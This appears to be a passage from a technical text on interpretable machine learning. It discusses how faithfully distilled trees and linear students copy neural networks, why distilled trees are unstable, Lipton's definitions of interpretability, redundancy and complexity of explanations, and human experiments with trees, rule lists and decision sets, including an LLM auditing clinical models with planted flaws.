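People often copy a network because it predicts better than simple models. A student can match most of the network's behaviour and still lose that advantage. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to its outputs. The linear model reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions (R² = 0.92). The table shows how well each model predicted the real costs.

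| Model | R² on real costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The network beats ordinary linear regression by only nine points of R². The student misses 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, and that 8% can easily contain most of what the network learned beyond a linear fit.

This explains why the student might do no better than ordinary regression, but not why it did much worse. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same population, the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. That is hard to believe for medical costs, so some of the drop probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or from a small test sample. The main point doesn't depend on the size of the drop.

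Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. The linear student's fidelity was about the same in that range as in the richest 10% (R² of roughly 0.65). But its predictions of the real prices were much worse than the network's in the middle range and better in the richest areas, where the network did badly. In the poorest 10%, fidelity fell to 0.289. Linear models are very simple students, and a tree or an additive model might keep more of a network's advantage. Comparing the student with the same kind of model trained directly on the data is an easy way to check.

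### An audit with planted flaws

Researchers seldom know what faults a real model has, so they can't tell whether a faithful copy would reveal them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves.

Liu and Yang trained eight models on the records of about 11,700 patients from the earlier part of a large stroke trial. They used logistic regression, explainable boosting machines, boosted trees and neural networks, training one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each model. The first predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a certain type of stroke. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The third had a sudden jump or drop in risk at an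 arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. It could get a model's predictions on any inputs but couldn't see inside the model. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones had flaws. In every run it had to write a formula as the model's student and list the model's problems. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run, and a program applied them.

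The students matched the original models closely, with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an additive formula fitted by an analyst. The match was weakest for neural networks, at 0.941. The students were also long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's formula, so they are easier to test than to read. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those 69. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three kinds of planted flaw found all 24.

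Fidelity was only loosely connected to finding faults, though. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, but missed it in all three runs. The flaw was the smallest of the reversed risk factors, and it was in a logistic regression, the kind of model its students copied most faithfully (average R² of 0.995). An accurate formula includes such a reversal, but someone still has to notice that the sign is wrong.

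Another planted flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious. It changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by 3.85 units of log-odds on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by 47. GPT-6 Astra found this flaw every time, but a student could miss it and still agree with the model on 99% of patients.

It also raised many false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed the check. Most of the failures described real but small problems, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. In 21 of the 24 runs on models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra still listed at least one problem. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report, so the study doesn't show how well it would find other kinds.

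Liu and Yang then checked whether the models' surprising patterns were true of patients. GPT-6 Astra had listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. A flexible model learns a lot of noise, and a faithful description of the model includes that noise.

### How a near-tie changes the tree

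Fidelity is only one of the things researchers measure. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected ways of evaluating explanations from 362 publications, sorted them into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. They list consistency as a separate aim from fidelity. A distilled decision tree can have high fidelity without being consistent, because repeating the distillation can produce a different tree with the same fidelity.

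The cause is usually a near-tie between two tests at the root. A greedy algorithm picks whichever test scores better on its sample, so a different sample can reverse the choice, and every test further down then splits a different group of cases.

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained a random forest to predict whether a mass on a mammogram is malignant. They then distilled it 100 times into trees with three levels of tests, using 1,000 new synthetic cases each time. In 44% of the runs, the tree first tested whether the mass had an irregular shape and then whether its margin was well defined. In another 18%, it ran these two tests in the reverse order.

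These two trees are the same rule with the tests in a different order. Both divide patients by the four combinations of shape and margin, then apply the same third test to each combination, so they end up with the same eight groups. Someone who saw only one of the trees might conclude that the shape matters most, or that the margin does. In a further 20% of the runs, the rule itself was different: the tree matched the most common one except that one test used a different age range.

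### Drawing cases until the choice is settled

One remedy is to keep drawing cases until the winner is clear. In the 2018 method of Zhou and colleagues, the algorithm compares the best test at a node with each alternative and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would reverse their order. It adds up these probabilities and draws more cases until the total is below a chosen limit, such as 10%. For a single alternative, the number of cases has to satisfy

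n > 2z²σ² / gap²,

where the gap is the difference between the two tests' Gini scores, σ measures how much the comparison varies from case to case, and z is 1.28 for a limit of 10%. The 2 is there because the current sample and the imagined fresh one both vary. With σ = 0.3, a gap of 0.01 requires about 3,000 cases and a gap of 0.001 about 300,000. If two tests tie exactly, no number is enough, so Zhou and colleagues stopped at 500,000 cases per test.

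They distilled the same random forest 100 times on each of eight datasets. For comparison, they also grew trees from a sample that was drawn once at the start and was nine times the size of the training data. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, with the test | Runs that gave the most common tree, with the test |
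|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With a fixed sample, every run on the depression data gave a different tree. The test helped a great deal there but much less on the car data. Small risks also add up over a whole tree. If each of a tree's 31 splits has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the tree repeats only about 20% of the time (0.95³¹).

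The depression data came from 836 people who each answered 88 questions. The most common tree asks a patient at most five of those questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time, so a psychiatrist could use it for a quick first screening.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to data on 7,214 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS audit. The teacher was a forest that predicted reoffending. They wanted a stable tree that people could examine for racial bias. Of the 15 tests in their tree, 13 use age or the number of prior offences, one uses sex and one uses race. The race test is at the lowest level and applies to 918 people.

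That test doesn't support strong conclusions. It is at the lowest level, where trees vary most, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often this tree came up in repeated runs. Their p-value of 0.015 for the group indicates only that the forest's predictions differ within it, and some feature other than race might explain the difference equally well.

A fidelity test would not have exposed this instability. In a later version of the study, Zhou and colleagues varied the maximum number of cases per test and found that this changed the trees' repeatability but not their accuracy or fidelity. When they used a small neural network as the teacher, more cases again led to fewer different trees.

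### Comparing whole trees

Settling one test at a time works only if the tests above it in the tree are also settled. Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare complete student trees instead. Their method trains 100 candidate trees on separate synthetic samples and groups those that use the same features in the same places. It keeps the best tree from each group and measures how closely these trees match the teacher on a common sample. If a different tree might well win on a fresh sample, the method draws a larger sample and starts again, up to a limit of 100,000 cases.

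On the mammogram data, the share of runs that gave the most common tree rose from 44% to 100%. On a second breast cancer dataset, it rose from 11% to 94%. The method also works for other students, such as short lists of rules, because it only needs candidates to compare. But it depends on the student being small. When trees could have seven levels on the second dataset, the method no longer improved stability, because too many candidates were almost equally good.

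One of their findings suggests that stability should not be a goal in itself. When they drew each feature independently of the others, three-level trees became more repeatable because unusual combinations of features make it easier to tell the candidates apart, even if no real patient has them.

Bastani and colleagues used a less strict measure. They extracted ten trees from their diabetes forest and, for each pair of trees, calculated the share of corresponding nodes that had the same feature and threshold.

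| Cases per node | Bastani and colleagues' method | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Their trees were far more similar to one another than born-again trees, which run short of data at the lower nodes. Still, with ten times as many cases, a third of the nodes differed between two trees from the same forest. Some of that difference may be harmless, since the two mammogram trees that swap shape and margin sort patients into the same groups even though they match at only two of their seven nodes, a score of 0.29. Also reporting how often two extracted trees give different answers would be more informative.

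### Why explanations need more stability than replacements

If a clinic replaces the 88 questions with the five-question tree, it can use any tree that is accurate enough. The path through the tree is the actual reason for each result, even if the clinic got that tree by chance. Zhou and colleagues accept this, but they require an explanation of the teacher to be reproducible. When 100 runs on the same forest give 100 different trees, only the parts that recur could be facts about the forest.

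Instability can also cause some harm when a tree replaces the teacher. Whenever two trees disagree, at least one disagrees with the teacher. Two trees that each match the teacher on 90% of patients can therefore give different results for up to 20% of patients, so a patient's result may depend on a random draw. The clinic can find out how many patients this affects by running several trees on its records.

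These methods all hold the teacher fixed. Retraining the forest on different patients could change it, and even a perfectly repeatable distillation would then give a different tree. Repeatability also doesn't prove that a tree uses the same features as its teacher. In the drug example, an algorithm that breaks ties by taking the first feature in the table would choose the diagnosis in every run, even though the network uses the drug.

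## What "transparent" and "interpretable" can mean

A student can copy its network closely, and come out the same on every run, and still be impossible for anyone to understand. Researchers often skip this problem by calling trees and additive models "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that papers constantly make such claims but rarely define the word. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term is ill-defined, rather than having an agreed definition that nobody had written down, and that claims about it therefore have a "quasi-scientific character". Researchers wanted interpretable models for different reasons and had different properties in mind.

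### Five reasons for wanting an interpretable model

The usual way to score a model needs only its predictions and the true answers. Lipton infers that people who also ask for an interpretation want something this score leaves out. For example, a company that uses a model to choose employees wants productive ones, but its choices also have to be legal and ethical, and nobody knows how to write that into the formula that training optimises. Lipton groups what people want from interpretation into five aims.

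One is *trust*. If trust only means confidence that the model predicts well, high accuracy on new cases is enough, without any interpretation. But trust can also mean being comfortable handing decisions over to the model, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only on cases that people also get wrong, handing over the decisions adds no mistakes, but if it fails on cases people find easy, it still needs a supervisor.

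Another aim is *causality*. Researchers hope that the associations a model learns, such as one between smoking and lung cancer, will point to causes. But an unobserved factor could cause both, so the model can only suggest hypotheses for experiments to test.

*Transferability* is whether the model keeps working when conditions change. The pneumonia model was right to predict low risk for asthma patients only while hospitals treated those patients aggressively. People can also change their behaviour in response to a model. FICO cited interpretability as a reason for training its credit-scoring models with logistic regression. Borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any better at repaying. A readable model presumably makes this easier to discover.

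The last two aims are *informativeness* and *fair and ethical decisions*. A diagnostic model can inform a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if its inner workings are obscure. For fairness, Lipton argues that people need to be able to contest a decision. This requires an explanation made up of claims that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are.

An explanation that serves one aim may be useless for another. If the bank uses its tree to make decisions, a refused applicant can see from the path through the tree which facts to dispute, but the bank can't learn from that path whether the tree will still work in a recession.

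### Three senses of "transparent"

Lipton uses "transparency" for understanding how a model works, and separates three senses of it.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton also describes it as being able to contemplate the entire model at once. A decision tree can meet the first description without meeting the second, because a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves may be too large to contemplate at once even though each path has only about ten tests. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks that, given how limited people are, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That still leaves a lot of room for disagreement, since a tree with seven tests and one with 1,800 differ by less than three orders of magnitude.

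*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Anonymous or heavily processed features rule it out. Even with ordinary features, a parameter's apparent meaning can change with the other features in the model. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

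*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep learning offers no such guarantee. Lipton notes that humans aren't transparent in any of these senses.

He concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not *intrinsically* interpretable. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, the bank's toy network has only two hidden units, so anyone can work through it in under a minute, whereas a tree with 1,800 tests is too large to keep in mind.

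A linear model is not always more transparent than a deep network. It often needs heavily engineered features to match the network's accuracy, and these make it less decomposable, even though it keeps its advantage in algorithmic transparency.

### Explanations after the fact

*Post-hoc explanation*, a rival idea of interpretability, provides useful information about a trained model without claiming to show how the model works. Lipton's examples include verbal justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, local approximations such as LIME, and lists of similar cases. If human decisions are interpretable at all, they are interpretable in this way, since people may decide by one process and explain by a quite separate one. Deep networks suit post-hoc explanation because researchers can visualise the features they learn or use those features to find similar cases. This approach also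 lets people keep using the accurate model.

The danger is that an explanation can be plausible but wrong. Lipton points to admissions decisions that people attributed to qualities like "leadership" or "originality" but that often resulted from racial or gender discrimination. Someone who tunes explanations until users like them may also produce misleading ones, deliberately or not.

He proposes that every claim about interpretability specify a definition. If a model is transparent in some sense, its makers can show that directly. If they offer post-hoc explanations, they should state what the explanations are for and give evidence that they serve that purpose. He also warns against giving up accuracy for transparency too readily, since a transparent model might win doctors' trust sooner but improve health care less in the long run.

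### Five models compared

The table applies these senses to four kinds of student and a network. It splits simulatability into following one decision and grasping the whole model. The larger tree is the size of the drone trees from two sections earlier. The soft tree is Frosst and Hinton's depth-8 tree for handwritten digits.

| Model | Can a person work through one decision? | Can a person grasp the whole model? | Do the parts have a meaning? | Is the training understood? |
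|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 15 nodes | Yes, about three tests | Yes, seven tests and eight leaves | Yes, if the features do | Partly: the steps are simple, but a near-tie can change the tree |
| Tree with 1,800 tests | Yes, about 11 tests if the tree is balanced | No | Yes, one test at a time | Partly, for the same reason |
| Soft tree | No, one path has 6,272 weights | No, about 200,000 weights | Partly: some filters make sense as pictures | No, training can get stuck |
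| GAM with ten feature shapes | Yes, ten readings and a sum | Partly: the curves fit on a page, but their combined effect takes arithmetic | Yes, unless features are strongly correlated | Yes, for splines fitted to the teacher's scores |
| Original network | No | No | The inputs often do, most hidden units don't | No |

The 15-node tree is the easiest to understand, but its training is less predictable than the GAM's. Fitting the GAM's splines by least squares gives a single best solution, as long as their flexibility is fixed and no feature's curve can be reproduced by combining the others. The mammogram trees of Zhou, Xu and Hooker were no larger than this one, but they often changed from one run to the next.

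The larger tree is transparent to someone checking a single decision, but not to someone who wants to know what the drone will do in general. The soft tree's filters are easier to read than hidden units, but the soft tree does worse than the 15-node tree in every column.

The network also has an advantage, because it can work with raw inputs, while the drone trees needed hand-designed features to match their networks closely. Lipton describes the same trade-off for linear models, though here the features probably made the trees only slightly harder to interpret, since a feature like the distance to the nearest target is easy to understand.

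### A transparent copy of an opaque model

Each "yes" the table gives a student model applies only to the student. If a bank distils its network into a 15-node tree but keeps using the network, the tree is transparent and the network is as opaque as before. The tree is then a post-hoc explanation of the network, and by Lipton's standard it needs evidence that it serves its purpose.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such simplified copies to scientific models. Newtonian physics fails at very large and very small scales, but engineers can use it for most everyday work because they know where it fails. Someone who relies on a simplified copy likewise has to know which inputs it is reliable on, which it fails on and which nobody has checked. An expert who knows this can use the copy to answer "what if" questions that can't be answered from an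 explanation of one decision. A lay person who receives the copy as "the explanation", without being told its limits, may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers in explainable AI generally avoided testing these limits.

### Conditions a path doesn't need

Even when the tree itself makes the decisions, its path can be a poor explanation. The bank's tree from the first section refuses anyone with a debt above 3, and otherwise lends if income is above 2.5. It refuses an applicant with income 2 and debt 1, and her path has two conditions, that debt is at most 3 and that income is at most 2.5. The condition on debt is irrelevant, because with that income the tree refuses at any level of debt. An applicant who reads the path might even think that having little debt counted against her.

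A set of conditions is a *sufficient reason* if it guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take. Here "income is at most 2.5" is sufficient by itself. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) calls a path *redundant* if some of its conditions can be removed without losing the guarantee. Even a well-built tree can have a redundant path, as the bank's tree does although it needs all its tests. Any tree with two possible answers and two useful tests on different features has one redundant path out of three.

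Larger trees can be much worse. In a later paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) consider a rule that returns "yes" if at least one of m conditions holds. They prove that every exact tree for this rule, including the smallest, has a path with m tests even though one condition is enough to explain the answer. With 20 conditions, that path tests 19 that fail before reaching the one that holds.

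A program can remove unneeded conditions in time polynomial in the size of the tree. It checks each condition in turn and drops it if the remaining ones still contradict every path to a different answer. In the bank's tree, the only path to "lend" requires an income above 2.5, which contradicts "income is at most 2.5", so the program can drop the condition on debt. After the program has checked every condition, the reason contains only conditions that are needed.

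Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva measured redundancy in trees that two learning programs built from a wide range of public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the first program's trees, which they limited to six levels of tests, and 46.9% in the second program's trees. These are some of the second program's trees.

| Dataset | Nodes | Paths | Redundant paths | Average share of unneeded conditions in those paths |
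|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15 | 8 | 87% | 34% |
| Heart scans | 15 | 8 | 87% | 65% |
| Bank marketing | 1,467 | 734 | 69% | 27% |
| Letters | 4,857 | 2,429 | 6% | 9% |

Keeping a tree small does not prevent redundancy. In each of the two trees with 15 nodes, seven of the eight paths were redundant. The huge letter tree had little redundancy, probably because it has 26 possible answers, so dropping a condition from a path nearly always makes a different letter possible.

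The 2022 paper also covers trees from algorithms that search for the best possible small tree. In four such trees, with 9 to 17 nodes, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. Izza and colleagues also took 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and each had at least one redundant path. In one deep tree for thyroid data, a path had 40 tests although five features were enough to determine the answer. Comparing 40 tests with five features slightly overstates the redundancy, because one path can test the same feature several times.

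They conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees ought not to count as interpretable. This is too strong for trees in general, because the path is still a correct record of what the tree did and a person can still follow it, so the tree remains simulatable. A reader would be wrong, though, to assume that every condition on the path made a difference. Software can remove the unnecessary conditions in a fraction of a second, but the reader then depends on a program rather than on the tree alone. If the tree is a student, even the shortened reason guarantees only the tree's answer, and the network might still change its decision when the applicant's debt changes.

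There can also be several irreducible reasons for the same answer. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, two conditions on the path are sufficient, but so are three conditions, two of which aren't on the path. It is easy to find one irreducible reason but much harder to find the smallest.

### Measuring interpretability by computing cost

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how the time needed to answer a question about a model's decision grows with the model's size. If the question belongs to a lower complexity class for trees than for networks, they consider trees more interpretable with respect to that question. The models they compare take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer.

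For a refused loan, their questions amount to these:

- What is the smallest number of the applicant's features that would have to change for the bank to lend?
- What is the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the refusal?
- Does a given set of features guarantee the refusal?
- If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a loan?

In the table, "fast" means polynomial time. The other problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Researchers believe that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder than the NP-complete ones and would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

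| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting combinations | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A tree makes counting easy because its leaves divide up all possible inputs. With ten yes-or-no features, a leaf reached after three tests on different features covers 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 combinations, and a program adds up the counts for the leaves labeled "lend". To find the fewest changes that would turn an applicant's result into "lend", it counts how many of the applicant's features conflict with the path to each of those leaves and takes the smallest number.

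In a linear model, each feature supports or opposes the decision by a fixed amount. A program can find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the features by their support and adding them in that order until they guarantee the decision. This doesn't work in a tree, where the value of knowing one feature depends on which others are known.

Networks are never easier than trees or linear models in this comparison, which agrees with the common view. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. Linear models and networks tie on counting, but Barceló and colleagues show that a program can quickly approximate the count well for a linear model and, under standard assumptions, cannot do so for a network. With a finer measure of complexity and one more unproved assumption, they also find that networks with six layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 on the question of fewest changes.

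Explaining a decision tree's answer can be harder when the guarantee is weaker. A bank, for example, might accept a set of conditions that settles the answer for 95% of possible applicants. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding such a set with no removable conditions is NP-hard even for decision trees, although it is easy when the guarantee must hold in every case. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) similarly reports that some explanations are computationally prohibitive for decision trees, rule lists and rule sets, while others can be computed quickly under the right conditions.

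### What interactions do to additive models

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) extended the comparison to GAMs. When each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values, the results for these four questions are the same as for linear models, and the method is much the same. Suppose the bank's GAM lends when the score is above zero, and an applicant gets +2.0 for income and −0.4 for debt. If the debt curve never falls below −1.8, the score can't drop below 0.2 while income stays the same, so income alone is a sufficient reason. Debt alone isn't a sufficient reason if the income curve falls to −1.0 somewhere, because the score could then drop to −1.4.

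This requires the lowest and highest points of each curve. For features with a continuous range, a program can calculate these points quickly if the curves are splines. If each curve is a neural network, finding them is intractable in the worst case, and so is answering the questions that depend on them. Bassan and colleagues report that the same is true of explainable boosting machines, which is hard to reconcile with how these models usually work. A curve built from threshold tests on one feature can change height only at those thresholds, so a program could check every step. Bassan and colleagues also point out that the problem becomes easy if each feature is sorted into a limited number of ranges, as many GAM programs already do.

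The computation needed to explain a model can also depend on whether the explanation is for its score or its decision. Shapley values are fast to compute for the score of a spline GAM because the score is a sum of per-feature terms. Computing them for the yes-or-no decision is #P-complete, because applying a cut-off at zero means the output is no longer such a sum. If a GAM student copies its teacher's logits, Shapley values are therefore fast to compute for its score but not for the decision based on that score.

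Interaction terms, which recovered much of the lost accuracy on the bike-rental data, remove the main advantage. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study neural additive models whose terms may combine several features. They prove that, for some fixed number of features per term, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. The theorem doesn't establish whether two is enough.

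Refaeli and colleagues also found two ways around the problem. One works when the interactions are sparse and overlap little. The other uses a stricter kind of reason, in which a missing feature may take a different value in each term. Suppose two terms share such a feature. When it is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2, so the total is always 1 and the bank lends. The stricter test allows both terms to be −2 at once, which gives −4, so the reason has to include the feature even though it doesn't affect the decision. But a program can then analyse each term separately. On nine benchmarks, they got much smaller reasons this way than standard algorithms did, and often faster.

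Computational complexity is a narrow measure of interpretability, and Barceló and colleagues don't present it as the definitive one. It describes the worst case, and the ranking depends on which questions one picks. It also compares types of model rather than individual models, so a tree with 15 nodes gets the same rating as a tree with a million leaves. The tree for the 20-feature parity function from an earlier section is that large, so "polynomial time" for it means polynomial in a million. Above all, complexity measures how quickly a computer, rather than a person, can answer the questions. A laptop can almost instantly find the fewest changes that would alter a drone tree's decision, but a person with a printout of its 1,800 tests would probably give up. Only experiments with readers can establish how large a tree people can handle.

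## What people can do with trees and additive models

Counting a tree's nodes is much quicker than testing the tree on readers, which takes recruitment, money and careful design. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how much they involve people. The most demanding kind tests an explanation in a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether people do the task better. A less demanding kind gives people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output for a given input or working out what would have to change to get a different output. The least demanding kind uses no people and relies on a proxy, such as the size of a tree.

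Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies for interpretability most appropriate for types of model that experiments have already tested on people. Craven and Shavlik had no such experiments to rely on when they counted the tests in TREPAN's trees in the 1990s. Several research groups have since run such experiments, mostly with simplified tasks.

### Working out an answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability directly. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three units per hidden layer. The tree was shown as a flow chart, and the other two as worksheets with a step for each multiplication and sum. The data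 were artificial, with two to five unnamed features, so nobody could answer from general knowledge.

People first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. They then had to say what the answer would be if one feature changed slightly, without space to redo the calculation.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
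| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Trees were clearly the easiest for people on both tasks. With the network, people's answers about the changed input were not significantly better than guessing. People did better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input, but its advantage on the original input could be due to chance.

The percentages overstate how many people worked out the answer, because a guess was right half the time. If everyone who failed to work out the tree's answer guessed, about 54% worked it out (54% plus half of the other 46% makes 77%). For logistic regression, the same calculation gives 27%. That is low for a model with a single weighted sum, which much of the literature treats as a standard example of transparency. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people didn't understand the worksheets, so a better layout might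 have helped. But a tree doesn't need a worksheet, which is an advantage for readers who dislike arithmetic.

Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations each calculation needs. At every test in a tree, the computer looks up a feature, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. In their example, one input goes through five tests and needs 17 operations, while another input to the same tree goes through ten and needs 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some needed over half an hour for a network. With trees, they also made more mistakes as the count rose. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because their counts varied less.

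### Trees, rule lists and tables

Bastani and colleagues showed their extracted trees to 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, who resembled the intended users. The students were asked to skip any question they couldn't answer within a minute or two. For the diabetes forest, they answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five matching questions about a *rule list*. A rule list is a chain of "if", "else if" and "else" statements, so each rule applies only to patients who matched no earlier rule.

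The students did better overall with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. When asked which parts of the model matter for patients who take arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list, where only the first three lines were relevant. A reader can see which tests lie below a branch in a tree, but in a rule list has to remember every condition that has already failed.

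A second comparison used the problem of balancing a pole on a cart. The students did about equally well answering three questions about a 15-node tree and about a *decision set*, an unordered collection of rules. One question was whether the policy ignores the cart's position, as it should in theory. It doesn't, and Bastani and colleagues suggest this is because the cart always started from nearly the same place in training. Someone who sees in the tree that the policy uses the cart's position has good reason to worry about what happens when the cart starts elsewhere.

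Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a real task, but it had no group that answered without an explanation, and the students may have known enough about diabetes to guess some answers. It therefore supports the claim that a modest tree is easier to use than a rule list, but it doesn't show how much the students learned about the forest from the tree. Bastani and colleagues could compute the answers to four of the five diabetes questions from the forest itself. Encouragingly, the tree gave the right answer to all four, while the rule list gave the right answer to three.

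Other comparisons of formats have had conflicting results. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a credit-scoring experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules. People preferred the tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and answered more accurately with them. But the paper also cites a 1992 study of games in which people preferred trees to tables. The best format probably depends on the task and on how many combinations there are to list. Another study it cites, from 2004, is relevant to soft trees because it found that people working with protein data preferred tests on one feature to slanted tests.

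### What slows readers down

Models of the same size can differ in how hard they are to read. To find out which kinds of complexity matter, Lage and colleagues wrote decision sets by hand and varied one or two properties at a time. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that readers couldn't rely on what they knew about people.

Each of the six experiments had 150 participants, but the results include only the 367 of the 900 who got enough practice questions right and didn't stop for several minutes. The results therefore describe people who can already use such rules. The table shows how much time each change added to a correct answer, with the range covering the food and medicine versions.

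| Change to the decision set | Added time |
|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's answer | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately, by name, instead of spelling them out in the rules | 7.9 to 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that readers have to treat as a unit, took people as much extra time as five or six more rules. Named definitions slowed people down, possibly because readers had to look in two places, although Lage and colleagues had expected the definitions to help.

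None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and think that any difficulty made people slower rather than less accurate. Under a time limit, it might well have led to more mistakes.

Lage and colleagues' readers also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change to the input would alter the result than to work out a recommendation, and they answered wrongly more often. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people answered the same kind of question faster than the original one, but they had just worked out the original answer. Lage and colleagues' readers probably had to work out both answers, as would a refused applicant who asks whether a smaller debt would have helped.

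If these results carry over to trees, a tree with TREPAN's m-of-n tests may take longer to read than a slightly larger tree with simpler tests, because a test such as "at least two of these three conditions" introduces a new concept. However, Lage and colleagues tested only decision sets, and readers can presumably process a familiar concept such as "distance to the nearest target" much faster than one invented for the model.

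### How far node count predicts understanding

A tree's number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out its answer for one input. The two inputs in Slack and colleagues' example went through the same tree, yet one needed almost twice as many operations as the other. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves has 1,999 nodes and paths of about ten tests, while a lopsided tree with 11 leaves has only 21 nodes but can also have a path of ten tests. Someone checking a single decision should find the longest paths in these two trees about equally hard to follow.

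Node count probably matters more to someone who wants to understand the whole tree, because that person has to look at every branch. But the students did better with a 31-node tree than with a much shorter rule list, so even for this purpose we can't rank models of different types by size. Within a single type, the best measure may vary with the problem. Slack and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers used people's performance to choose among decision trees. Whether node count or average path length was the better proxy depended on the dataset.

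So a researcher who halves the number of leaves in a tree has very likely not made it harder to read, but can't claim to have made it twice as easy. There is also no evidence here about how well people read very large trees. The drone trees have about 1,800 tests each, some 120 times as many as the 15-test tree that the students read.

### A tree with nameless features

A more recent experiment shows that people might be able to follow a tree without learning anything about what it does. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled networks that play the video game MsPacman into trees. An image network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers. In the worked example, a reader checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7.

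Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four game states, timed them, and had them rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust. The experiment can't support that conclusion because it didn't compare the tree with another kind of model, or the participants with people who saw no model. Qian and colleagues chart the answers to each question but don't report overall accuracy.

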